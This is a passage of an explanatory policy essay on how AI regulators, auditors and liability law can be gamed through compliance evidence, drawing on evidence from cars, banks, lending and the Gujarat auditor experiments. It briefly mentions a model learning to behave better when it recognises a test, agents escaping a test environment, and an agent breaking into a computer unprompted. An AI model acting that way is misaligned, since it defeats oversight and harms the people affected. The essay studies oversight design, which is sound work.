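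Black and colleagues also found that lenders put plenty of effort into producing evidence of compliance. Executives could overrule the fair-lending team, and some accepted an alternative model only if it performed exactly as well as the original. Staff then wrote memos justifying the disparity to the examiner. One engineer said that many lenders wanted "a credible performance" of the search for a fairer model. A few built thousands of candidate models, but most removed one input at a time, a method that several engineers considered useless for complex models. Lenders kept using it partly because regulators had accepted it. Although the law covers other groups, lenders tested mainly for differences by race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that.

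The study shows that supervision led to testing, but it did not measure lending outcomes, so it cannot show whether discrimination fell. Miranda Bogen, one of its lead researchers, acknowledges in Elicitation's *(Un)supervised* that nobody knows what lenders would have done under a different regime, though she thinks discrimination might have been far worse. The sample also left out small lenders, and people who run compliance programs may describe them generously. But the interviewees volunteered many embarrassing details, which is a reason to take seriously their account of why the testing happened.

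The regime has proved fragile because a new administration can change what examiners look for without changing the statute. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced it would stop bringing cases based only on statistical evidence of bias, and later removed liability for unintended disparities from its main lending rule.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The table compares the cases that involved a test or a reported estimate with the position of frontier AI developers.

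| Case | How predictable was the check? | Who produced the evidence? | How costly was gaming? | Could anyone check the outcome later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel tests | Completely | Facilities that carmakers funded | Cheap | Yes, from fuel use on the road |
| Sixth-day air monitoring | Completely | State and local agencies | Cheap for plants with spare capacity | Yes, by satellite |
| Bank risk models | Largely | The banks | Cheap, and it saved capital | Yes, from defaults within a year |
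| Fair-lending examinations | Visits were routine, but methods were left open | The lenders, for examiners to inspect | The cost of a written justification | In principle, from lending records |
| Frontier AI | Largely | Mostly the developers | Cheap compared with training a model | For common faults, but rarely for catastrophes |

Frontier AI safety tests are currently predictable, as the car test was. Developers choose many of the tests themselves and know the public ones well. A model might even learn to recognize a test and behave better during it without anyone intending this, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. But predictability is also the easiest condition to change. Once a company has released a model, a regulator can test the version customers use, without notice and with new questions, much like measuring a car on the road. This would not work for a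 model that the developer uses only internally. The regulator would then need the kind of access bank examiners have, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not provide for routine examinations of that sort.

The developer also runs most of the tests or pays for them. We can't tell from the older cases how much this matters, because the carmakers paid for a test that was also predictable, and the banks had discretion as well as a financial stake. A randomized experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, comes closer to separating these influences.

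Gaming is probably cheaper for an AI developer than it was for a carmaker. Tuning a model to a known test, or rerunning the test and reporting the better result, costs little compared with training the model. The air monitoring study suggests that a regulator could counter this with continuous monitoring. Polluters could suppress emissions for one day in six, but doing so every day would have meant running cleaner plants. Continuous monitoring of a deployed model would force a developer to keep up its good behavior for as long as customers use the model, so gaming would cost about as much as compliance.

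AI differs most from these industries in how well outcomes can be checked. Reynaert and Sallee had data on millions of refuellings, and Behn and colleagues had data on more than a thousand defaults a year. Some AI harms are frequent enough for this kind of study. Researchers could compare a developer's claims about how often its safeguards fail, or how often its agents exceed their instructions, with what happens in ordinary use. Catastrophes are too rare to study this way. In the earlier example of care before release, 1,000 releases would lead to about five accidents if developers spent $50 million on each release and about ten if they spent $20 million, and chance could obscure even that difference. No regulator will observe 1,000 comparable frontier models soon enough for the results to be useful, and the public would not accept ten accidents costing $10 billion each in order to learn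 which developers were careful.

Regulators could instead track lesser events that might precede a catastrophe, such as agents escaping a test environment or outsiders defeating a safeguard against weapons development. These events are common enough to count. But the count would become a target, and a developer could lower it by fixing frequent minor failures while neglecting the rare ones that could kill people. German banks' models ranked borrowers well but still understated the total risk, and it took five years of actual defaults to show this.

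## Do audits close the gap?

Fuel receipts exposed the gap at carmakers, and loan defaults exposed it at banks, but frontier AI has no comparable record. Lawmakers in Illinois and California are turning instead to auditors, outside specialists who check what a developer has told the regulator. Auditors make a developer more likely to be caught cutting corners. If they can recognize empty evidence, developers also have less reason to produce it.

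Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a round of tests, and the developer could save $20 million by skipping it. If *p* is the chance that someone discovers the breach and *F* is the penalty, skipping the tests pays unless

p × F > $20 million

The economist Gary Becker analyzed crime this way in 1968, treating an offender as someone who compares the likely gain with the punishment and the odds of being caught (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*).

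| Penalty for one violation | Chance of discovery needed to cancel a $20 million saving |
|---|---|
| $1 million (maximum under California's SB 53) | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois) | No chance is high enough |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $300 million (3% of a $10 billion turnover, as in the EU's formula) | About 7% |

If the fine is $1 million, even a perfect audit would not give a developer a financial reason to run a round of tests that costs $20 million, because skipping it would still save $19 million after paying the fine. The state might count the skipped round as several violations, but it would have to prove twenty to cancel the saving, or two hundred if auditors caught only one breach in ten.

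Besides a fine, the developer risks losing customers. If a scandal would lose it $200 million of business, a 10% chance of discovery cancels the $20 million saving on average. The audit then deters mainly through publicity, so its effect depends heavily on whether the public sees the result. Making the developer hand back the $20 million when caught still leaves an incentive to cheat, because a developer that escapes detection half the time keeps $10 million on average.

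### When higher fines lead to fewer audits

Raising the fine may lower the chance that a violation is discovered, because auditors also respond to incentives and a higher fine leaves them less to find. Economists study this problem as the inspection game.

Suppose the fine is $50 million. An audit costs the auditor $2 million, and catching a violation is worth $10 million to the auditor in fees and reputation. If the auditor always looked, the developer would always comply, and looking would be a waste of money. If the auditor never looked, the developer would never comply. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which each side is unpredictable enough to leave the other indifferent:

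audit rate = developer's saving / fine = 20/50 = 40%

violation rate = cost of an audit / value of a catch = 2/10 = 20%

If the fine doubles to $100 million, the audit rate falls to 20%, and the violation rate stays at 20%. The fine does not appear in the second equation because the violation rate depends on the auditor's incentive to audit. The higher fine therefore reduces public spending on audits but does not increase compliance.

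Agarwal and colleagues' version of this game also includes the auditor's cost of a false accusation. If that cost is $2 million in the example, the violation rate rises from 20% to 33%, because a violation must be more likely before an audit is worthwhile. A developer could have the same effect by having its lawyers dispute every finding.

The paper studies the training of AI models, with one model answering programming questions and another checking the answers. It notes that this equilibrium is generally not stable when the players learn gradually, so its training method keeps adjusting the rewards. Regulation may be unstable in a similar way, since regulators tend to be strict after a scandal and relaxed after a few quiet years.

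The result changes if the auditor cannot audit less often when the fine rises. If the law fixes the audit rate at 40%, a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $40 million, twice the saving, so the developer complies. Illinois similarly fixes the frequency of audits by requiring one every year. However, a statute can fix the frequency of audits much more easily than their thoroughness, so the auditor may still respond to a higher fine by checking less carefully. Illinois's maximum fines are also too low to deter this developer at any audit rate.

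### What an audit does to the evidence

Audits can help even when they catch nobody. In the earlier two-effort example, each unit of real effort earned 0.4 points and each unit of evidence effort earned 1 point. With a reward of 2 per point, the developer chose only 1.07 units of real effort.

Suppose an auditor reads the evidence before the regulator scores it. The auditor ignores repeated attempts at the same test and gives no credit for long passages that describe no work. This halves the score from evidence effort, to 0.5 per unit. The developer's two conditions become

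1.8 = a + b/2

1 = b + a/2

where *a* is real effort and *b* is evidence effort. Solving them gives real effort of 1.73 and evidence effort of 0.13. The table shows other possibilities, leaving out the cost of the audit.

| Score per unit of evidence effort | Real effort | Evidence effort | Compliance score | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.72 |
| 1 (no audit) | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 0.77 |
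| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 3.57 |
| 0.45 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.78 |

Below 0.8, stricter rules no longer reduce real effort. Going below 0.45 brings no further gain, because the developer has already stopped producing empty evidence. The compliance score falls by more than half as safety improves, so a regulator that judged the audit by the developer's scores would think the audit had failed.

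The top row represents a bad audit, in which the auditor works through a checklist of required documents. This makes paperwork more valuable, and real effort drops to 0.80, below the 1.00 that the developer would choose with no rule. Whether an audit narrows or widens the gap therefore depends on what the auditor gives credit for, which the regulator also cannot easily observe.

### The auditor is a second agent

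The regulator relies on the auditor to look carefully and report honestly, so the auditor is also an agent with hidden actions. Its interests can be closer to the developer's than to the public's. An auditor that earns $500,000 a year from a client, and hopes to keep it for five years, risks $2.5 million by reporting bad news. If the regulator discovers one false report in twenty, being caught must cost the auditor at least $50 million to offset the incentive to lie. If the regulator discovers one in five, $12.5 million is enough.

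The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit each year. Ordinarily, the factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 factories, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

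- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory by lot, so that no factory could pick a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, which the factory could not withhold.
- **Back-checks.** Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

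Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so their incentives mattered more than the choice of auditor.

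Honest reporting also reduced pollution. In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Unlike the studies of AI developers, this experiment measured both the official record and the real outcome. As in the two-effort example, the record looked worse while the outcome improved.

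The experiment changed the auditors' incentives but not the pollution limits or the measurements, so it is good evidence that an auditor's dependence on its client does harm apart from how predictable the test is. The treated factories received random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund shouldn't expect the whole benefit.

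More inspection is not enough by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a related experiment that increased government inspections in Gujarat. Average pollution barely fell. The regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters and was already good at choosing those factories for inspection, so the extra visits mostly found violations that it did not punish.

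### What an AI auditor can see

Unlike a pollution auditor, who can put a probe in a chimney, an AI auditor needs access to the model, its training records and the people who decided to release it, most of which the company controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

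Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including how it uses its own models internally. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and judge the third and fourth not yet feasible.

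This ranking implies that, under existing laws, a developer could hire a capable and honest auditor, pass its audit and still have deceived the auditor about something important. A narrow audit would also miss a lot. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so an audit limited to the products customers use would not have examined the danger.

An AI audit also goes out of date faster than an audit of a factory's chimney, which changes little from month to month. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with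 automated monitoring of the model and new reviews after each major release or incident.

They are more confident that it is a problem for developers to pay their own auditors than they are about how to fix it. They call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. They also want standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for a favorable auditor. Shopping around can help a developer even when no auditor is corrupt. If each of three auditors would mistakenly clear a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all three and publish the best result will get a clean report 66% of the time.

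Waiting periods would further shrink an already small pool of available experts. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others, which argues that California must strengthen its supply of evaluators, lists two contributors who have since changed jobs, one to Anthropic and the other to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser who is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced the report, but they show how few people have the necessary expertise and how soon an auditor may go to work for a company they have audited.

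Brundage and colleagues also have an interest in this debate. Their paper lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain work from compulsory audits. Their case for a large auditing industry therefore calls for some caution. Their account of what auditors cannot yet do calls for less, because admitting those limits is unlikely to win auditors work.

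Gujarat's back-checks would be the easiest part to transfer to AI audits. A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. This would catch invented results and careless testing. It would be less useful for checking the most important judgments, such as whether the tests covered the right dangers, because competent, honest auditors can disagree about those.

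### Paying auditors to be vigilant

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose giving private inspectors a much larger role. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. The government would supervise them and could take away their licenses.

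Specialist private regulators could update their methods much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The risk is that they would compete by being lenient, since developers choose among them. Licensing is meant to prevent this, but the government can revoke a license for poor results only if it can detect them. That is feasible for common faults, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in ordinary use. For catastrophes, the government would still have to judge compliance evidence, which would now reach it through the private regulator.

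Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modeled how a government should pay these private regulators in *Both Eyes Open*. One natural scheme is to pay a regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches. They found that this fails when developers can tell how diligent a regulator is, because developers then cut corners only under lax regulators, and diligent regulators earn no bounties.

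They recommend what they call vigilant incentives, which reward the regulator every time except when the government finds that it missed unsafe behavior it should have caught. Suppose diligence costs $1 million and the payment is $5 million:

| | Diligent regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Behaves safely | Cuts corners |
| Income under a bounty | −$1 million | $0 |
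| Income under vigilant incentives, if the government discovers every miss | $4 million | $0 |
| Income under vigilant incentives, if it discovers one miss in ten | $4 million | $4.5 million |

With these numbers, the government has to discover more than one in five misses for evaluators to earn more by being diligent. Vigilant incentives thus depend on something like Gujarat's back-checks. The scheme also differs from ordinary practice in AI, where evaluators are paid even if they find nothing wrong and may not be hired again if they embarrass the client.

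### Developers move effort toward what the auditor examines

Even a diligent auditor cannot examine everything, and the developer may know where it will look. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a case where the auditor sees only summary statistics, with random noise added to protect the privacy of real people the data may describe. The auditor must divide limited precision and follow-up capacity among different kinds of harm. The developer sees this division and then decides where to work on reducing harm.

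The worked example has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1. The public gives the first a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of 1 each. The developer cares only about its exposure to the audit and the cost of its own work, so without an audit it would do nothing and the weighted total harm would be 5.

| | Attention divided equally | Most attention on the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Work on each harm | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
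| Harm remaining | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Total, weighted by how much the public cares | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Simple total | 2.51 | 2.59 |

When the auditor concentrates on the first harm, the developer more than doubles its work there and nearly stops working on the other two. The weighted total of harm falls by 5%, so the public is better off, but the simple total rises. The auditor now also sees those other two harms least clearly, so the audit report would make overall safety look better than it is.

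This model is theoretical, uses invented numbers, and assumes that the developer has no concern for harm beyond its exposure to the audit. But the fair-lending interviews described similar behavior among lenders, who tested mainly for what examiners checked. An auditor of frontier models might likewise concentrate on biological weapons, where good tests exist, and find that the developer's work on manipulation or loss of control had declined. Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor predict the developer's response before dividing its own attention among harms. In their preliminary simulations, where the public cared about some harms more than others, planning this way cut their measure of poorly observed harm by 20% to 44%. They also show that dividing attention in proportion to harm is not always best.

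### Who chooses, pays and licenses AI auditors

Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor must be independent of the developer, but Gujarat's auditors were outside firms too. Separate ownership does not help much if the auditor depends on the client for next year's contract. The first audits under SB 315 are not due until 2028, so the state still has time to add random assignment or back-checks.

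In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 establishes a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Like Hadfield and Clark's proposal, SB 813 relies on private specialists within a public framework. The registry could give auditors an incentive to meet the state's standards if the state is willing to remove those that don't.

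Neither law removes the contract between the auditor and the company. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), first published by CalMatters, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand, and she is a politician arguing for stronger rules, but it matches what the economics would predict. Evaluators themselves seem to want a change, since more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluation.

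On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act* (2026), which would go much further. The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large frontier developer, defined as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so the change would bring in a company that trains powerful models before it earns much revenue.

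State assignment would remove the developer's power to choose its auditor, which was one of the main changes in Gujarat. An evaluator who works inside the company all year can also see when a model changes, which should help keep findings up to date. Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't specify who would pay. A levy on developers, paid into a state fund, would come closest to the Gujarat design. Insurers might pay for audits too, although they would have their own reasons to look for problems or avoid finding them.

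An evaluator who spends years in one company may come to share its outlook, or hope to work there. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit this, but they would have less of the knowledge that makes an inside position valuable. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger in AI.

AB 1 would also change the financial deterrent. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. If a suspension would cost a developer $100 million, a 20% chance of suspension would offset the $20 million saving, which SB 53's fine barely reduces. But the power is for emergencies, and a developer that expected the state to use it only after a disaster would estimate a much lower chance of suspension.

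Another bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would give auditors something easier to count. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and have them independently verified. The state could also require a minimum share for risk mitigation. The amount of computing power is harder to fake than prose, but the label for how it is used is no harder to fake. A developer could classify work that mainly improves its product as risk mitigation, and an auditor who checked the totals without understanding the projects would approve it.

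According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), California's Attorney General co-sponsors both bills, which carry out recommendations from a report by the Newsom administration and in places go beyond it. Mowshowitz, a commentator who favors strict regulation of frontier AI, endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. Neither bill is law yet, and federal law could override them. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

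Anthropic has circulated a different federal draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that evaluators would not need a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was not precise enough.

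It may make sense not to require licenses at first, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and a slow licensing process might keep out new ones or protect established ones. But without licenses, the government has one less way to penalize an auditor that misses what it should have caught. Clark, whose proposal with Hadfield depends on licensing, co-founded Anthropic. The company may have concluded that Congress would not accept a licensing system, or it may prefer weaker oversight of its evaluators, and the draft is consistent with either explanation.

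### What an honest audit cannot establish

If a state solved these problems by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund, repeating a sample of their work and giving them full access, their reports would be honest. But audits under SB 315 would still check compliance rather than safety. A developer that promises little in its framework and does it can pass, and may receive a better report than one that promises a great deal and falls slightly short. To change this, the legislature would have to set a safety standard for auditors to apply.

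Even with such a standard, testing reveals little about rare failures. If an auditor makes 1,000 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and none succeeds, the safeguard's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar attempts by criminals would succeed. Criminals might also think of a method that the auditor did not try, and the 1,000 failed attempts would provide no evidence about it.

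The problem is worse for accidents that have never happened. In the example of care before release, spending $50 million instead of $20 million lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. An auditor could confirm that the developer spent the money and that its staff did skilled work, but could not measure the reduction in risk, because there are no past accidents of that kind to count. The auditor would have to judge the developer's argument that its precautions work, and both could make the same honest mistake.

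## Can liability and insurance close the gap?

Liability relies less on compliance evidence than an audit does, because a court makes the developer pay for harm that has already happened. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has the same reason to prevent accidents as the public does, and a polished report doesn't reduce what it owes. Economists have long found liability attractive for this reason.

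In the two-effort example, each unit of real effort was worth 3 to society but only 1 to the developer. Suppose liability raises the developer's gain to 3 per unit and the regulator drops the compliance score. The developer then chooses the efficient levels, 3 units of real effort and no evidence effort. Society's net gain is 4.5, compared with 2.97 under the best rule based on the score. With liability, the regulator doesn't have to know what care costs or which tests are informative, and the legislature doesn't have to list the harms in advance. For example, 40 people injured in an accident can sue even though the accident isn't a catastrophe under California's SB 53.

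This result depends on the developer expecting to pay in full, which it often won't.

### When to use liability and when to regulate

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that help decide between liability and regulation. The last column applies them to frontier AI.

| Consideration | What it favors | Frontier AI |
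|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if the company does | The developer usually knows more |
| Whether the company can pay for the harm | Regulation, if it cannot | It can pay for most accidents, but not the largest |
| Whether victims would sue | Regulation, if many would not | Victims may be unable to trace the harm to a model |
| Administrative cost | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm | There are few developers, so supervising them all is feasible |

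Courts can be much cheaper than regular inspections because they examine a developer's care only after an accident. If the yearly risk of an accident is 1%, a court would do this about once a century, whereas yearly inspections would require a hundred examinations. The court can therefore spend more on each examination and look much more closely. Shavell (2012) showed this in a model of negligence, the rule under which a company pays for harm only if it was careless.

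Some features of frontier AI favor liability and others favor regulation, which suggests using both. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining them is generally better than using either alone when the regulator knows too little about the risk and companies sometimes escape paying for harm.

The two-effort example gives another reason to combine liability with regulation. Suppose liability can raise the developer's gain from real effort to at most 2. Liability alone then produces 2 units of real effort and a net gain of 4. If the regulator also rewards the compliance score at 1.25 per point, real effort rises to 2.5 and the net gain to about 4.4, still with no evidence effort. Without the added liability, the developer began to put effort into evidence once the reward passed 0.625. Liability therefore lets the regulator be twice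 as strict before the rule backfires, because evidence effort is more burdensome for a developer already busy with real work.

### Harm larger than the company's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what such a company does. Let *x* be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society wants to minimize

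x + p(x) × h

If the company is liable for any harm it causes, it minimizes

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

because it cannot lose more than it owns. It therefore takes too little care whenever its assets are less than the harm, and the less it owns, the less care it takes.

A hypothetical developer has assets of $20 billion and a model that could cause an accident costing $100 billion. A precaution would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%.

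value of the precaution to society = 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million a year

value of the precaution to the developer = 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million a year

If the precaution costs $150 million a year, the developer will turn it down, even though it would prevent more than three times that much expected harm.

The developer may also release a model that it should have withheld. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million of it. A model that earns $400 million a year therefore looks profitable to the developer, although the expected harm is more than twice the earnings.

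The largest developers are not judgment-proof for many accidents, meaning they have enough assets to pay the damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compared the finances of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with the size of possible claims, and each company had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A catastrophe could cause losses many times larger than that. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company with $500 billion could pay about 3% of that amount.

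Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose the law requires the $150 million precaution. A developer that skips it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, while one that takes it owes nothing if an accident happens. The developer now takes the precaution because it removes all of its liability instead of half.

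But a court has to judge from documents and testimony whether the developer was careful, so compliance evidence matters again. A developer that meets the legal standard also pays nothing for the harm its models still cause, so it may release too many risky ones. The standard may also be too low. Trout notes that courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, which doesn't help if every developer takes too little care.

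### Proof, delay and causation

Even a developer that could pay damages may expect to avoid paying them. If victims of the $100 billion accident would win their lawsuits only half the time, the precaution is worth $50 million a year to the developer instead of $100 million. If the victims who win would also wait ten years after the accident to be paid, and the developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, the precaution is worth only about $19 million a year, unless the court adds interest.

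Victims struggle to prove negligence or a defect because most of the evidence is inside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls this proof an "impossible burden." The institute campaigns for stricter liability, but Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) reports that many legal scholars have reached a similar view because AI systems' decisions are so opaque. "Impossible" is too strong, since California has already obtained some of OpenAI's internal messages by subpoena, though with redactions. But an injured individual has far fewer resources than a state.

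Product liability is less strict than it is often described as being when a claim concerns defective design, as most complaints about an AI model would. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 restatement of American law moved such claims toward weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

One remedy is to let the accident itself count as evidence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding to negligence law a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the kind of failure that occurred. This would suit a case where an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer without being told to. It would help less if a criminal used a model to plan an attack, because the model may have worked as designed.

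Causation can also be hard to prove in attacks like that. The criminal may also have used a textbook, a search engine and a rival company's model, and might have succeeded without any one of them. Under strict liability, victims don't have to show that a developer was careless, but they must still show that its model caused the harm.

### Charging more for ordinary accidents

If victims win only half of their cases, a court could restore the incentive by doubling the damages. This works for a $1 billion accident but changes nothing for the $100 billion accident, because the developer already loses everything it owns.

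The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes getting around this limit by awarding punitive damages for smaller harms correlated with uninsurable ones. For example, a developer whose AI agent escaped and did $10 million of damage might owe far more, because the escape revealed a risk of something much worse. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such damages may be unconstitutional, that correlated harms may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Even accurate damages deter a developer only to the extent that it recognizes the risk.

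In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products that act partly on their own, such as self-driving vehicles. These products cause ordinary accidents and may also carry a risk of harm so extreme that no company could fully pay for it. Chen and Hua find that making the company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if it reduces research, because it discourages excessive autonomy.

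Suppose a product causes expected ordinary harm of $10 million a year and expected extreme harm of $5 million, but the company would pay for only $1 million of the extreme harm. If courts charge $1.40 for each dollar of ordinary harm, the company expects to pay $14 million for ordinary harm and $1 million for extreme harm, which equals the total expected harm of $15 million.

| Research result | Saving to society | Saving to the company |
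|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of harm fall by 10% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Only extreme harm falls, by 40% | $2 million | $0.4 million |

The company has the right incentive to do research that makes the product generally safer, but much too little incentive to do research aimed at the extreme risk. In the version published in the *Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets extreme risk, and that regulation limiting that risk can do better. This fits frontier AI well, since lawsuits over bad medical advice may improve a model's accuracy without giving its developer much reason to study how the model might help someone make a pathogen.

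### Records that developers design

Liability is attractive because it can target harm directly, without using compliance evidence as a proxy. But courts also need evidence, and an AI developer can influence what its product records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that act as doctors.

When a patient of such a system gets worse, the AI may have made a mistake, the patient may have ignored its instructions, or the disease may have run its course. If a court can tell these apart from the record of logs, warnings, prescriptions and outcomes, strong liability for the AI's errors works as the standard theory predicts. If it can't, a payment that gives the developer a reason to take care also insures patients against the results of their own behavior. Chan finds that the best rule depends on what the record shows, and may be strict liability,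 negligence, protection from liability for developers that meet set conditions, or no liability.

Chan uses the term "algorithmic defensive design" for a developer's choices about both the medical advice and the record courts will later use to judge it. Suppose the system ends every consultation by telling the patient to see a human doctor if symptoms persist. The warning helps some patients, but most people will stop reading it because it appears every time. It will still be in the log when a patient sues, so it becomes evidence effort, which liability was supposed to make worthless.

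A legislature could respond by specifying what the system must log, so that the developer doesn't choose which facts to record. This is easier in medicine than for a frontier model with millions of different uses, because many patients have similar conditions and courts have long experience with malpractice.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor reduces or removes liability for a company that has met stated requirements. This makes compliance evidence directly valuable, because the right document can save the company from paying damages.

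There is a serious case for a safe harbor that protects compliant developers from lawsuits. Courts make mistakes, and a company that fears paying for accidents it could not have prevented may abandon a useful product. In a model where both courts and regulators err, Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that letting regulation displace lawsuits can be efficient when an activity's social benefits exceed the harm expected from companies that take too few precautions. A safe harbor also gives developers a reason to accept standards that a state might struggle to impose.

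Whether a safe harbor improves safety depends on what the developer has to show to qualify. In the judgment-proof example, strict liability fails to make the developer take the $150 million precaution. A harbor available only to developers that take the precaution would succeed, because it would save the developer $200 million a year in expected damages. If publishing a $1 million document is enough to qualify, the developer publishes the document and skips the precaution.

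A safe harbor of the second kind is also worth more to a careless developer. It saves $200 million a year for a developer with a 1% risk of an accident, but only $100 million for one that has already cut the risk to 0.5%. In the two-effort example, a developer with no stake in avoiding accidents would put no effort into real safety, however strongly the regulator rewarded the score. A safe harbor wouldn't remove the developer's whole stake, since customers would still leave after a disaster.

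Illinois considered such a shield in 2026. Under Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore protect ordinary carelessness, which liability is meant to discourage. The statehouse reporter Camryn Cutinello described the bill as an OpenAI initiative, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called the company's support a notable shift from opposing restrictive bills.

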